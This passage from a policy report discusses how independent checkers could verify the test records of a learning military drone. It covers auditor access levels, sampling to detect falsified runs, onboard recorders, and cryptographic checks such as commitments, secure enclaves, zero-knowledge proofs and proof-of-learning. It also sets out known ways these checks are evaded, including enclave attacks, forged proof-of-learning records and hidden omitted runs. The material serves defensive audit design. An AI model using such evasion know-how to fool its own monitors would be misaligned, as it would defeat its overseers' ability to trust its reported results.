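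The other group, five scientists from government-funded research centres, did use the flight data, but only after Boeing and TRW had processed it. They received about a third of the signals. They could therefore check only the last steps of TRW's calculation. Godfrey (2007), in *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members*, later found that the scientists had analysed 17 seconds of data and could have used about 7 more. In those extra seconds the software still selected the warhead, but the probability it assigned to one decoy rose rapidly. Godfrey also concluded that only a rerun of TRW's simulations could have confirmed the company's explanation for a change in its reference data. A checker of the patrol drone would likewise need the raw camera images, because a list of the objects the developer's software found would omit any it missed.

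Nichols's experience also shows why a checker needs the exact design. In 1996 it assessed a planned addition to TRW's software by building its own version from scattered documents, because the programme office was restricting contact with TRW to protect trade secrets during a competition. Nichols concluded that the addition was unlikely to help. Two years later, its engineers were allowed to talk to TRW's and discovered that two parts of their version differed from TRW's design. They found that a corrected version could perform well against the simpler threats.

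Nobody can repeat a live run exactly, even with all seven records. The wind and light will differ, and the person playing the intruder won't take the same steps. If a gust moves the drone half a metre, its camera records different images, the drone learns something slightly different from them, and it may choose another route on the next lap. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, point out that two situations may look the same to a person without being equivalent for the machine.

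A replay on a computer avoids this problem by feeding the recorded images and feedback into a copy of the drone's software. The copy should make the same choices and finish in the state stored before run 58. Some numbers may still differ in the last digit, because parallel processors can add values in a different order, which changes the rounding. The checker and the developer therefore have to agree beforehand on how large a difference counts as a mismatch. A replay also can't test different choices. If the copy turns left where the original turned right, the recording contains no images of what lay to the left.

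### Five levels of access

An army could give a checker anything from a one-page summary to a continuous feed from every drone in service. Each level in the table includes the ones above it.

| Access | What the checker can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Whether 8 failures in 200 runs would justify the claim | Whether the figures are true |
| Run-by-run records | When the failures came, and whether the scoring was consistent | Whether the records are accurate |
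| Replay from snapshots | Whether the software did and learned what the developer reported | Whether the recorded inputs are genuine and the tests were hard enough |
| New tests on a copy | How one version copes with conditions that the developer did not choose | What the drone will learn later |
| Monitoring in service | Whether the drone has changed since its tests | Rare failures that have not happened yet |

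In practice, a checker gains the most from being able to run new tests instead of only replaying old ones, because new tests can reveal faults that the developer never tested for. Porter and colleagues recommend that developers neither know the exact measures testers will use nor collect training data at the test sites.

New tests can take a long time, though. If a frozen copy of the final version completed 59 runs without a failure, the checker could conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 5%. But a drone that fails 4% of the time has only a 9% chance of passing that test. For an 80% chance of confirming that such a drone is below 5%, the checker would need about 2,700 runs, which is realistic only in simulation. Confirming that it is below 10% would take about 120 runs. A developer who wants an outside check that needs fewer runs should therefore claim a limit comfortably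 above the failure rate it expects.

Proposals for auditing civilian AI companies use similar scales. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out four levels. At the first, auditors spend a few weeks testing a system, mostly through its ordinary interface. At the second, they repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations and check that the model they were given matches the one in use. These two levels are better at finding honest mistakes than fraud. The third adds continuous monitoring, and a certificate lapses when the system changes materially. The fourth uses tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections, which are meant to detect active deception. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out three levels, and likewise only the deepest includes using private information to validate a company's reported safety results.

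These are proposals, and the deeper levels are still largely untried. *Frontier AI Auditing* expected its third level to become possible in early 2027 at the earliest, assuming large investments. An army that offered replay from snapshots would be going further than most civilian developers do.

### How many runs to replay

The checker may not need to replay all 200 runs. Suppose the drone really failed 28 times, and the developer changed 20 of those records to successes. If the checker picks 27 runs at random, the chance that none of the altered ones is among them is

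(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (154/174) ≈ 0.047

So the checker has about a 95% chance of picking at least one. Smaller frauds are much harder to catch:

| Altered records among the 200 | Runs to replay for a 95% chance of picking at least one |
|---|---|
| 20 | 27 |
| 10 | 51 |
| 5 | 90 |
| 3 | 126 |
| 1 | 190 |

The lower rows matter because a developer close to the limit needs to falsify only a few records to pass. If the drone failed 12 times, changing three records would bring the total down to nine, or 4.5%. A sample of 27 is enough to show that the reported figure is not wildly false, but too small to settle a close result.

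The calculation also holds only if replaying an altered record always exposes the alteration. If replays expose only half of the alterations, the chance of catching at least one of the 20 false records with 27 replays drops to about 75%. A developer who edited the intruder out of the images as well as changing the score might pass every replay. The developer must also hand over or seal all 200 records before learning which ones the checker has picked, and cryptographic methods can show that nobody changed them afterwards.

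A developer would find it harder to leave a bad run out of the records for a learning drone than for a frozen one. The learning drone would normally have changed during the missing run, so its state at the end of one recorded run would not match its state at the start of the next. The developer could hide the gap by restoring the snapshot from before the bad run and flying again. The checker should therefore compare the records with a flight count that the developer doesn't control, such as the test range's log.

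Even 200 perfect replays would show only that the developer reported the tests honestly. The tests might still have been easy, with every run flown in daylight and the intruders in bright clothing. The share of test cases that contain a real threat also matters. Porter and colleagues give the example of a system that detects 99% of mined routes and correctly clears 95% of safe ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, it is right 97% of the time. If only one route in ten is mined, 69% of its warnings are correct, and if one in a hundred is mined, only 17% are. Most nights at an airbase have no intruder, so a drone with an honest and impressive test record could still raise mostly false alarms there, set off by animals such as foxes.

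### Recording built into the machine

A checker can use these records only if somebody kept them. During the Gulf War, the Patriot had no internal data recorder. Portable recorders were available, but American commanders did not use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The Patriot's project manager later said it had succeeded against 70% of Iraqi Scuds, but GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reported that the two main documents offered as evidence did not support this figure. In a second review that year, GAO found strong evidence of a destroyed target for only about 9% of launches, and weaker evidence for another 16%. Some of the other Patriots may also have hit, but no one can now establish how many.

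Porter and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses proposed that almost every military system with AI should have a "built-in infrastructure for recording data", or BIRD. The machine would record its inputs and actions, which they consider the bare minimum for diagnosing a decision. It would also record the steps in between, and a secure network would collect and store the results from tests, exercises and real missions. They rejected handwritten notes because people can't keep up with the volume of data and leave out details that affect the machine.

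Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) explain in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* why the steps in between matter. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian that year, its software might have mistaken the person for a harmless object, misjudged where the person was, wrongly predicted that the person would be out of the way in time, or recognised the danger and left the braking to the safety driver. The car would have hit the pedestrian in each case, but engineers would have to fix a different part of the system. Similarly, if the patrol drone ignores an intruder, a checker needs to know whether it failed to detect the intruder or mistook them for a guard.

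Built-in recording could also provide evidence about abilities that the drone isn't yet allowed to use. Porter and colleagues compare this to the training of young doctors, who perform simple tasks under supervision and explain what they would do in harder cases. The drone could start by only reporting intruders, while recording when it would have chased them. Checkers could then judge decisions made in real conditions without exposing anyone to the risk of a chase.

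One uncompressed high-definition camera produces about 670 gigabytes an hour, so 200 half-hour runs would fill 67 terabytes. Compression would reduce that a great deal, but a replay with compressed images might not match the original. Snapshots of what the drone has learned take much less space. If it has 10 million learned numbers, each snapshot takes about 40 megabytes, and saving one before every run adds only 8 gigabytes. A developer could therefore fairly object to the expense of storing video, but not of storing snapshots.

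Recorders also use space, weight and power that a small drone may not have. Engineers don't always know which of a neural network's internal numbers are worth keeping, so Porter and colleagues suggest recording widely at first and cutting back later. The stored records would also give an enemy a new target, since altering them might corrupt the drone's training or its test results. Recording is of little use if testers cannot see the data, and Porter and colleagues report that trade-secret claims had already turned several otherwise understandable systems into black boxes for testers.

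They advised the Department of Defense not to pursue online learning for the time being, and preferred occasional retraining on experiences that the drones had saved and engineers had checked. Sparrow and colleagues suggested a compromise in which a system learns in the field but cannot act on what it has learned until someone has examined it. Both approaches would make a checker's job far easier, but would remove the quick adaptation that is the main reason for wanting such a drone.

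Some of the tools already exist. The U.S. Army's *GVSC Releases Open Source Robot Data Recording Tool* (2020) announced free recording software for robots, and the Naval Postgraduate School's *Data Strategy for Autonomous Systems* describes work on recording and playing back unmanned missions. The Department of Defense's *Gold Standard Science Report* (2025) refers to capturing the raw data and code behind the department's research so that others can replicate a result, and the department's rules for weapons testing set a similar aim.

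### Who could do the checking

A checker has to be independent, hold the right clearance and understand the software. Precedents suggest that it is hard to find a checker who meets all three requirements.

| Possible checker | Independence | Access to secret records | Technical skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative auditor | High | A legal right, which agencies can resist | Often has to hire it |
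| Allied test centre | Moderate, since its own forces may use the drone | Depends on what the owner shares | High |
| Cleared academics | Depends on their funding and past work | Officials can refuse it | High |
| International inspectorate | Potentially high | None at present | Nobody has built it up yet |

GAO answers to Congress, so it meets this report's definition of independence, but its review of the 1997 missile test showed its limits. The programme office took about four months to release key documents. Ghoshroy, who worked on the review, wrote that he was in effect its lead analyst because the allegations were highly technical and he had the necessary background. GAO partly made up for this by hiring sensor experts from Utah State University, who found that a cooling failure had reduced the sensor's detection range by about 7% but had not ruined its data. Ghoshroy later accused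 GAO of suppressing evidence of misconduct, which its management denied.

GAO's legal right to records does not guarantee that it will get them. In September 2026 it finished an 18-month audit of data access by teams from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* reports that two agencies did not respond to GAO's requests about that access, and that others withheld some answers. These were civilian agencies, and a military programme office would have stronger grounds for delay.

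Academics who are able to check a test may still be denied the records. MIT tried to investigate the work of two scientists from its own Lincoln Laboratory on the 1997 test, but the missile-defence agency refused to open the classified documents. In 2006 the Pentagon appointed one of its own employees to investigate, with full access. Godfrey, who ran the Air Force's office for basic research, interviewed nearly 50 people and found no research misconduct, though he judged that official claims about the test had been too broad. He also confirmed that nobody could have investigated without the classified records. By then eight years had passed since the disputed analysis, memories had faded and one important participant had died.

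Experts who already have clearance often have ties to the programme, because in a narrow field with one customer, almost everyone who knows the subject has worked for that customer. Officials of the National Academy of Sciences and the American Physical Society told GAO that the five scientists who reviewed TRW's software were "insiders" who were unlikely to be very critical. They recommended a panel with both supporters and critics. Norman Augustine, the retired executive who advised Godfrey, acknowledged a similar difficulty in his own case.

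An ally can avoid some of these ties and may have its own data. Two weeks before the Scud attack in 1991, Israeli forces, who did use recorders on their Patriots, gave the US Army data showing that the system lost accuracy after running continuously for eight hours. The Army corrected the software, but the new version reached the battery the day after the attack. Israel could find the fault because it operated the weapon, but that also made it a user rather than an independent checker. An ally that did not plan to buy the drone would be more independent, but the owner would have less reason to share anything with it.

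An international inspectorate is the furthest off. On 21 November 2026, states meeting in Geneva gave experts two years to develop an international instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Even if a treaty follows, inspectors would probably get a country's learned software and mission logs only after a long dispute. Monitoring where such weapons are based would be a more realistic first task.

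For an American drone, the most practical checker is probably GAO, with a small technical panel that includes at least one known critic of the programme. The panel could work in a secure room at the test range and choose the 27 runs itself. If the owner agreed, an allied centre could repeat a few replays on its own computers. Congress would need to require the records in the development contract, because it would be too late to ask for the snapshot from before the 57th run once the 200th was over.

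## Ways to check a result without handing over the data

Even in a secure room, GAO's panel would have to see the drone's logs and snapshots, and the owner might refuse to show them. Cryptographers and engineers have developed several ways to check a claim while revealing less of the data, or revealing it later. Most were designed for ordinary software, and nearly all are harder to apply to a system that learns in use.

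### Fingerprints of the records

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, or fingerprint, often 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the file or to find a second file with the same code. Publishing the fingerprint of a test log on the day of the test, which cryptographers call a commitment, lets an army keep the log secret and still prove later that it has not altered the log.

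*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed commitments for a treaty that would ban weapons from choosing their own targets but allow remote-controlled ones. The two kinds may differ only in their software, so inspectors could not tell them apart in advance and would instead check individual attacks afterwards. A recorder would store what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands. The state would keep this record, and a "glass box", whose design is public, would store only the record's fingerprint and the time. Inspectors would collect the fingerprints on regular visits.

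*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) describes how the treaty organisation would check the record of an attack some months later, when the record is no longer useful to the enemy. The organisation would pick the attack at random or because something looked suspicious. It would then ask for the original record, compute the fingerprint again and compare the two fingerprints.

The developer of the patrol drone could commit to its test logs in the same way. Suppose the log of run 57 is the number 570, where the final 0 means the drone missed the intruder. A toy fingerprint is the remainder after dividing the log by 97, which is 85. The developer publishes 85 that evening. If it later changes the log to 571, a success, the remainder becomes 86 and the checker notices. But if the developer falsely records 571 from the start, it publishes 86, and the false log will match its fingerprint.

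Connecting the glass box directly to the machine makes false entries harder to create. Gubrud and Altmann suggest a second box on the weapon that detects each shot independently. On the drone, a box could count take-offs and fingerprint the camera images before the developer's software processes them. The developer could still stage an easy test in front of the camera.

An enemy could work out a short record from its fingerprint. For run 57, the enemy could compute the fingerprints of both possible scores and see which one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before computing the fingerprint, and revealing that number only when it opens the record.

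The checker can also open some runs without seeing the rest. The developer combines the 200 fingerprints in pairs, combines the results in pairs, and continues until one code remains, a structure known as a Merkle tree. To prove that run 57 belongs to the published code, the developer needs to show only eight other fingerprints, or 256 bytes. The checker could therefore pick 27 runs to replay and never see the other 173, but it would see those 27 in full. Altmann expects most records to be safe to show after a wait of months, probably not much more than a year. That may be long enough for video of an attack, but not for an update rule that the army still uses.

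The order in which drones exchange messages may affect what each one learns, and fingerprints from separate drones do not establish that order. *Transforming the Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), written by staff of the US National Security Agency, proposes recording the messages in a distributed ledger. Every machine keeps a copy of the same record, and a shared procedure settles the order of the entries. In the paper's hypothetical example, drones and ground robots are searching for lost hikers when one drone goes silent, and evaluators use the ledger to trace the problem to a sensor fault near dense foliage.

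The paper notes that the ledger's ability to handle so much data "remains to be empirically tested", and that storage and privacy could become problems as the number of machines grows. An enemy who captured one drone might get the records of all of them. Storing only fingerprints in the ledger would help with both problems. The ledger protects against later edits only if different organisations hold the copies. If the developer controls every drone, it could rewrite every copy, so a fingerprint published elsewhere would be better protection.

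### A sealed computer that signs the score

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to test a secret model on secret questions. For the patrol drone, it might work as follows:

1. The sealed computer starts a program that both sides have inspected. It signs a statement identifying that program, using a secret key that the hardware maker controls.
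2. The developer and the checker verify the signature. The developer then sends the drone's snapshot in encrypted form, and the checker sends the test images and the scoring program.
3. The computer runs the test and releases only the score, signed together with the fingerprints of the snapshot, the images and the scoring program.

The check hides the test images from the developer and the snapshot from the checker. Anyone can later compare the fingerprint of a drone in service with the one on the certificate.

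The team tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion learned numbers, on sealed computers rented from Amazon. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The model had to run in compressed form on an ordinary processor, where it produced 1.8 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on an unsealed graphics processor. Each token cost about 48 times as much. The paper's figure of 21.7 times compares the two kinds of processor without the sealing. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 51.4%, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with sealed areas could cut the extra cost to about five times. The slowdown would matter less for a drone whose network had 10 million learned numbers, 800 times fewer than Llama's.

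Both sides have to trust the hardware, and an attack reported soon after the paper's publication made that harder. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, writes that it defeats the latest protections from all three major chipmakers, which Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* names as Nvidia, AMD and Intel. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. Amazon's system is not on that list, but the faster version that Schnabl and colleagues hope for would rely on chips such as Nvidia's. According to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers forged a certificate that passed at Intel's highest level of trust, and Intel and AMD consider physical tampering outside the scope of their protections.

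This matters for a weapons test because one side has to house the machine. A developer that houses it might forge a score, and a checker that houses it might extract the snapshot. The two could guard it together, or run the test on several makes of hardware. Schnabl and colleagues point out that using several makes protects better against a false score but protects the secrets less well, because a single compromised machine could leak them.

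Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use a certificate after an accident to prove that the model driving it had passed its audit. If the car learned in use, the certificate would have to cover the version that was driving at the time of the accident. The model's fingerprint changes with every update, so anyone can see that the old certificate no longer matches. But the fingerprint doesn't show whether an update slightly changed one number in 10 million or made a system start ignoring intruders.

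### Proving a score without showing the model

Without relying on a trusted chip, a zero-knowledge proof can convince a checker that a secret model produced a certain score. The developer first commits to the snapshot, then runs the test and writes every step of the network's calculation as an equation, such as one stating that a number is the product of two others. There may be billions of these equations, so the developer's software combines them into polynomials, expressions such as x² + 3x. Two of these polynomials are equal for every x only if all the equations are correct.

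The checker picks a value of x at random and tests whether the two polynomials are equal there. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d values of x. If d is a million and the checker picks from 2^100 values, a false calculation has less than one chance in 10^23 of passing. The developer also mixes in random numbers so that the checker can find out nothing about the model's learned numbers from the answers beyond the score.

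South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built a general tool for this. It makes a proof for each test input and bundles them. A bundle normally shows the model's answer to every question, but a further proof can hide these and reveal only the total. A user who later doubts an answer can challenge the developer to prove that it came from the same model. Their times for a single proof were:

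| Model | Learned numbers | Time to make one proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small network that recognises handwritten digits | 3,600 | 0.3 seconds |
| Part of a network that generates faces | 1.07 million | 142 seconds |
| Small language model | 250,000 | 46 minutes |

Making the proof took 20 times as long for the language model as for the face generator, although the language model had a quarter as many learned numbers, because the time depends on how many operations the model performs. The language model's proof also required a 219-gigabyte file. Checking the proof took less than three seconds.

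Such proofs have become much faster since then. *DiFR* (2025) still described them as impractical for large language models, citing a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion learned numbers, after 986 seconds of preparation. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) needed 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor to prove the processing of 4,096 tokens by a model with 32 billion learned numbers. The proof still took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

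Sable does not hide the model, though. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's learned numbers. He also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that does hide these numbers and works on a model with about 400 billion of them. It handles about 111 tokens a second on one processor when it batches texts, but by default each proof checks only one token of the model's output.

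Both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, which avoids rounding differences between machines. Sable's version chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of cases. If an army flew a drone with the original model but proved a score for the whole-number version, the proof would apply to a different test article from the one it flew. To avoid this, the army would have to fly the whole-number version too.

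*zkLLMPoT* (2026) is closer to what a tester needs because it proves how large a hidden language model's error is on a given text. For a text of 512 tokens, the proof took 15.7 seconds for the smallest model tested, with 125 million learned numbers, and 130.6 seconds for the largest, with 13 billion. The developer also has to commit to the model beforehand, which takes about half an hour for the largest. A frozen model needs only one commitment, but a learning drone would need a new one for every version the checker wants to ask about. At the same rate, committing to a network of 10 million learned numbers would take about 1.3 seconds, so committing to its state after each of 200 runs would take four or five minutes. If the drone updated itself once a second, committing to every update in 200 half-hour runs would take more than five days.

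Video could take more computing time. At ten images a second, the 27 half-hour runs chosen for checking contain 486,000 images. If each took one second to prove, proving them all would take nearly six days on one processor.

Faster checks keep less secret. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the developer commits to all the intermediate results but reveals only a random sample. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion learned numbers, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an older system. However, each check reveals some of the model's learned numbers, and a sample can miss a small change.

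Even a perfect proof verifies only the calculation, and South and colleagues acknowledge that their tool is only as useful as the evaluation it proves.

### Checking how the machine learned

A proven score describes only one version of the system, so to trust the history in the experience log, a checker also needs evidence that each update followed the stated rule. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer because it is long and often random, and each step depends on the state left by the previous one. It describes one approach, in which a developer commits to its data and model, proves that the data produced the model, and later answers auditors' questions with further proofs. An auditor could learn, for instance, how many of the drone's training images showed an intruder at night, without seeing any of them.

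*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that one system could prove an update to a network of 10 million learned numbers in under a second. At one update a second, the proofs for a half-hour run would take up to half an hour. But such proofs do not hide the training procedure, so a proof for a learning weapon would expose its update rule. The army might therefore show the proof only to a checker with security clearance.

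The checker could also repeat some of the learning. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed that developers save a model's learned numbers at intervals during training, along with the data used in between. A checker starts from one saved state, repeats the training up to the next and accepts the record if the result is close enough to the saved one. The checker has to allow for some difference because different processors seldom give exactly the same answer.

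That allowance turned out to be a weakness. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), who include several of the method's inventors, showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that a cheat could forge records that passed the check, with less effort than honest training takes. They concluded that nobody can make the check provably secure without a better understanding of how neural networks learn. A checker who accepts an approximate match in a replay would face the same problem.

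Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, removed the need for an allowance for rounding differences. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, each small number is lost to rounding and the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Such differences build up over many training steps.

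In one method, the developer and the checker both calculate with extra digits and then round. This usually gives the same answer, but one machine may get 1.00499 and round down to 1.00 while the other gets 1.00501 and rounds up to 1.01. The developer therefore records which way it rounded when a result is close to the boundary, and the checker copies that choice. The method was tested on two models, with 23 million and 117 million learned numbers, and each came out identical on three types of graphics processor. The checker had to correct only about 20 to 25 roundings per update. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the checker.

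If the two final models differ, the parties can find the first disagreement by comparing fingerprints. They compare the states halfway through training, then halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. For 360,000 updates, about 19 comparisons will find the update where the two training histories first differ. A judge can then repeat that one update instead of the entire training.

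A learning drone would need a rounding record for every update. If the checker's copy rounds one number differently, the copy starts the next update from a different state, and later updates can widen the gap. A developer that retrains between missions can keep this record in a data centre, but a drone that learns in flight has to make it on board. The compressed record for the larger of the two models was about 20 megabytes per update. At one update a second, a half-hour run would produce 36 gigabytes, and the drone's processor would also have to do the extra arithmetic.

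Srivastava and colleagues' method requires the checker to have both the training data and the model, so it protects secrets only by limiting who sees them. That suits a cleared panel better than the public. The method also leaves the developer a little room to cheat by choosing how to round borderline numbers. Srivastava and colleagues think the effect would be small because there are so few of these numbers, but they leave a full study to later work.

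### What nuclear inspectors can teach

Nuclear inspectors similarly need to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how it works. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*. Inspectors fire neutrons through the object and count how many reach each detector behind it. The counts would normally form a picture of the design, so the owner secretly preloads the detectors with the reverse of the expected picture.

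For example, if a real warhead would let 300 neutrons through at one point, the owner preloads the detector there with a count of 700. A real warhead then brings the total to 1,000 at every point, so the inspectors see only a blank picture. A fake that let 450 through would give 1,150. To stop the owner from adjusting the detectors to suit a fake, the inspectors randomly choose which set of detectors to use on the object and which to use on a warhead they already trust.

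This resembles a zero-knowledge proof for a drone because the inspector gets an answer without seeing the design. However, the warhead check compares an object with a trusted example, and a drone that learns keeps changing, so no example stays valid for it. Two drones of the same model that nobody has tampered with will differ after a month in different places, so a mismatch would not indicate cheating. A match would prove only that the two drones are the same, which doesn't show that either can find an intruder.

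Software is also easier to swap than a warhead, and Altmann warns that a state could load a different version soon after an inspection. But engineers can copy a snapshot of the software exactly and test the copy thousands of times, which nobody can do with a warhead.

### Trials on real machines

None of this work reports a trial on a physical unmanned system. The closest is a company announcement, Lagrange Labs' *Lagrange Demonstrates Verifiable AI Autonomy in Anduril Lattice SDK Environment*. It describes reconnaissance software that ran in a development kit from the weapons maker Anduril. The software assessed threats, chose a response and planned movements while producing a proof of each decision. The company calls this a production demonstration, but the announcement does not specify a vehicle, the size of the models or how long each proof took.

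Gubrud and Altmann's scheme is still only a design. Altmann writes that engineers need to develop it, test it in simulation and study ways to cheat it before trying it on hardware. He suggests that states could cooperate on those trials as they have on nuclear verification, for example in the United Kingdom–Norway project. Fingerprints would probably be the easiest method to try first. Armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks, so they would need to add only the glass boxes, some widely available software and a way for inspectors to collect the codes.
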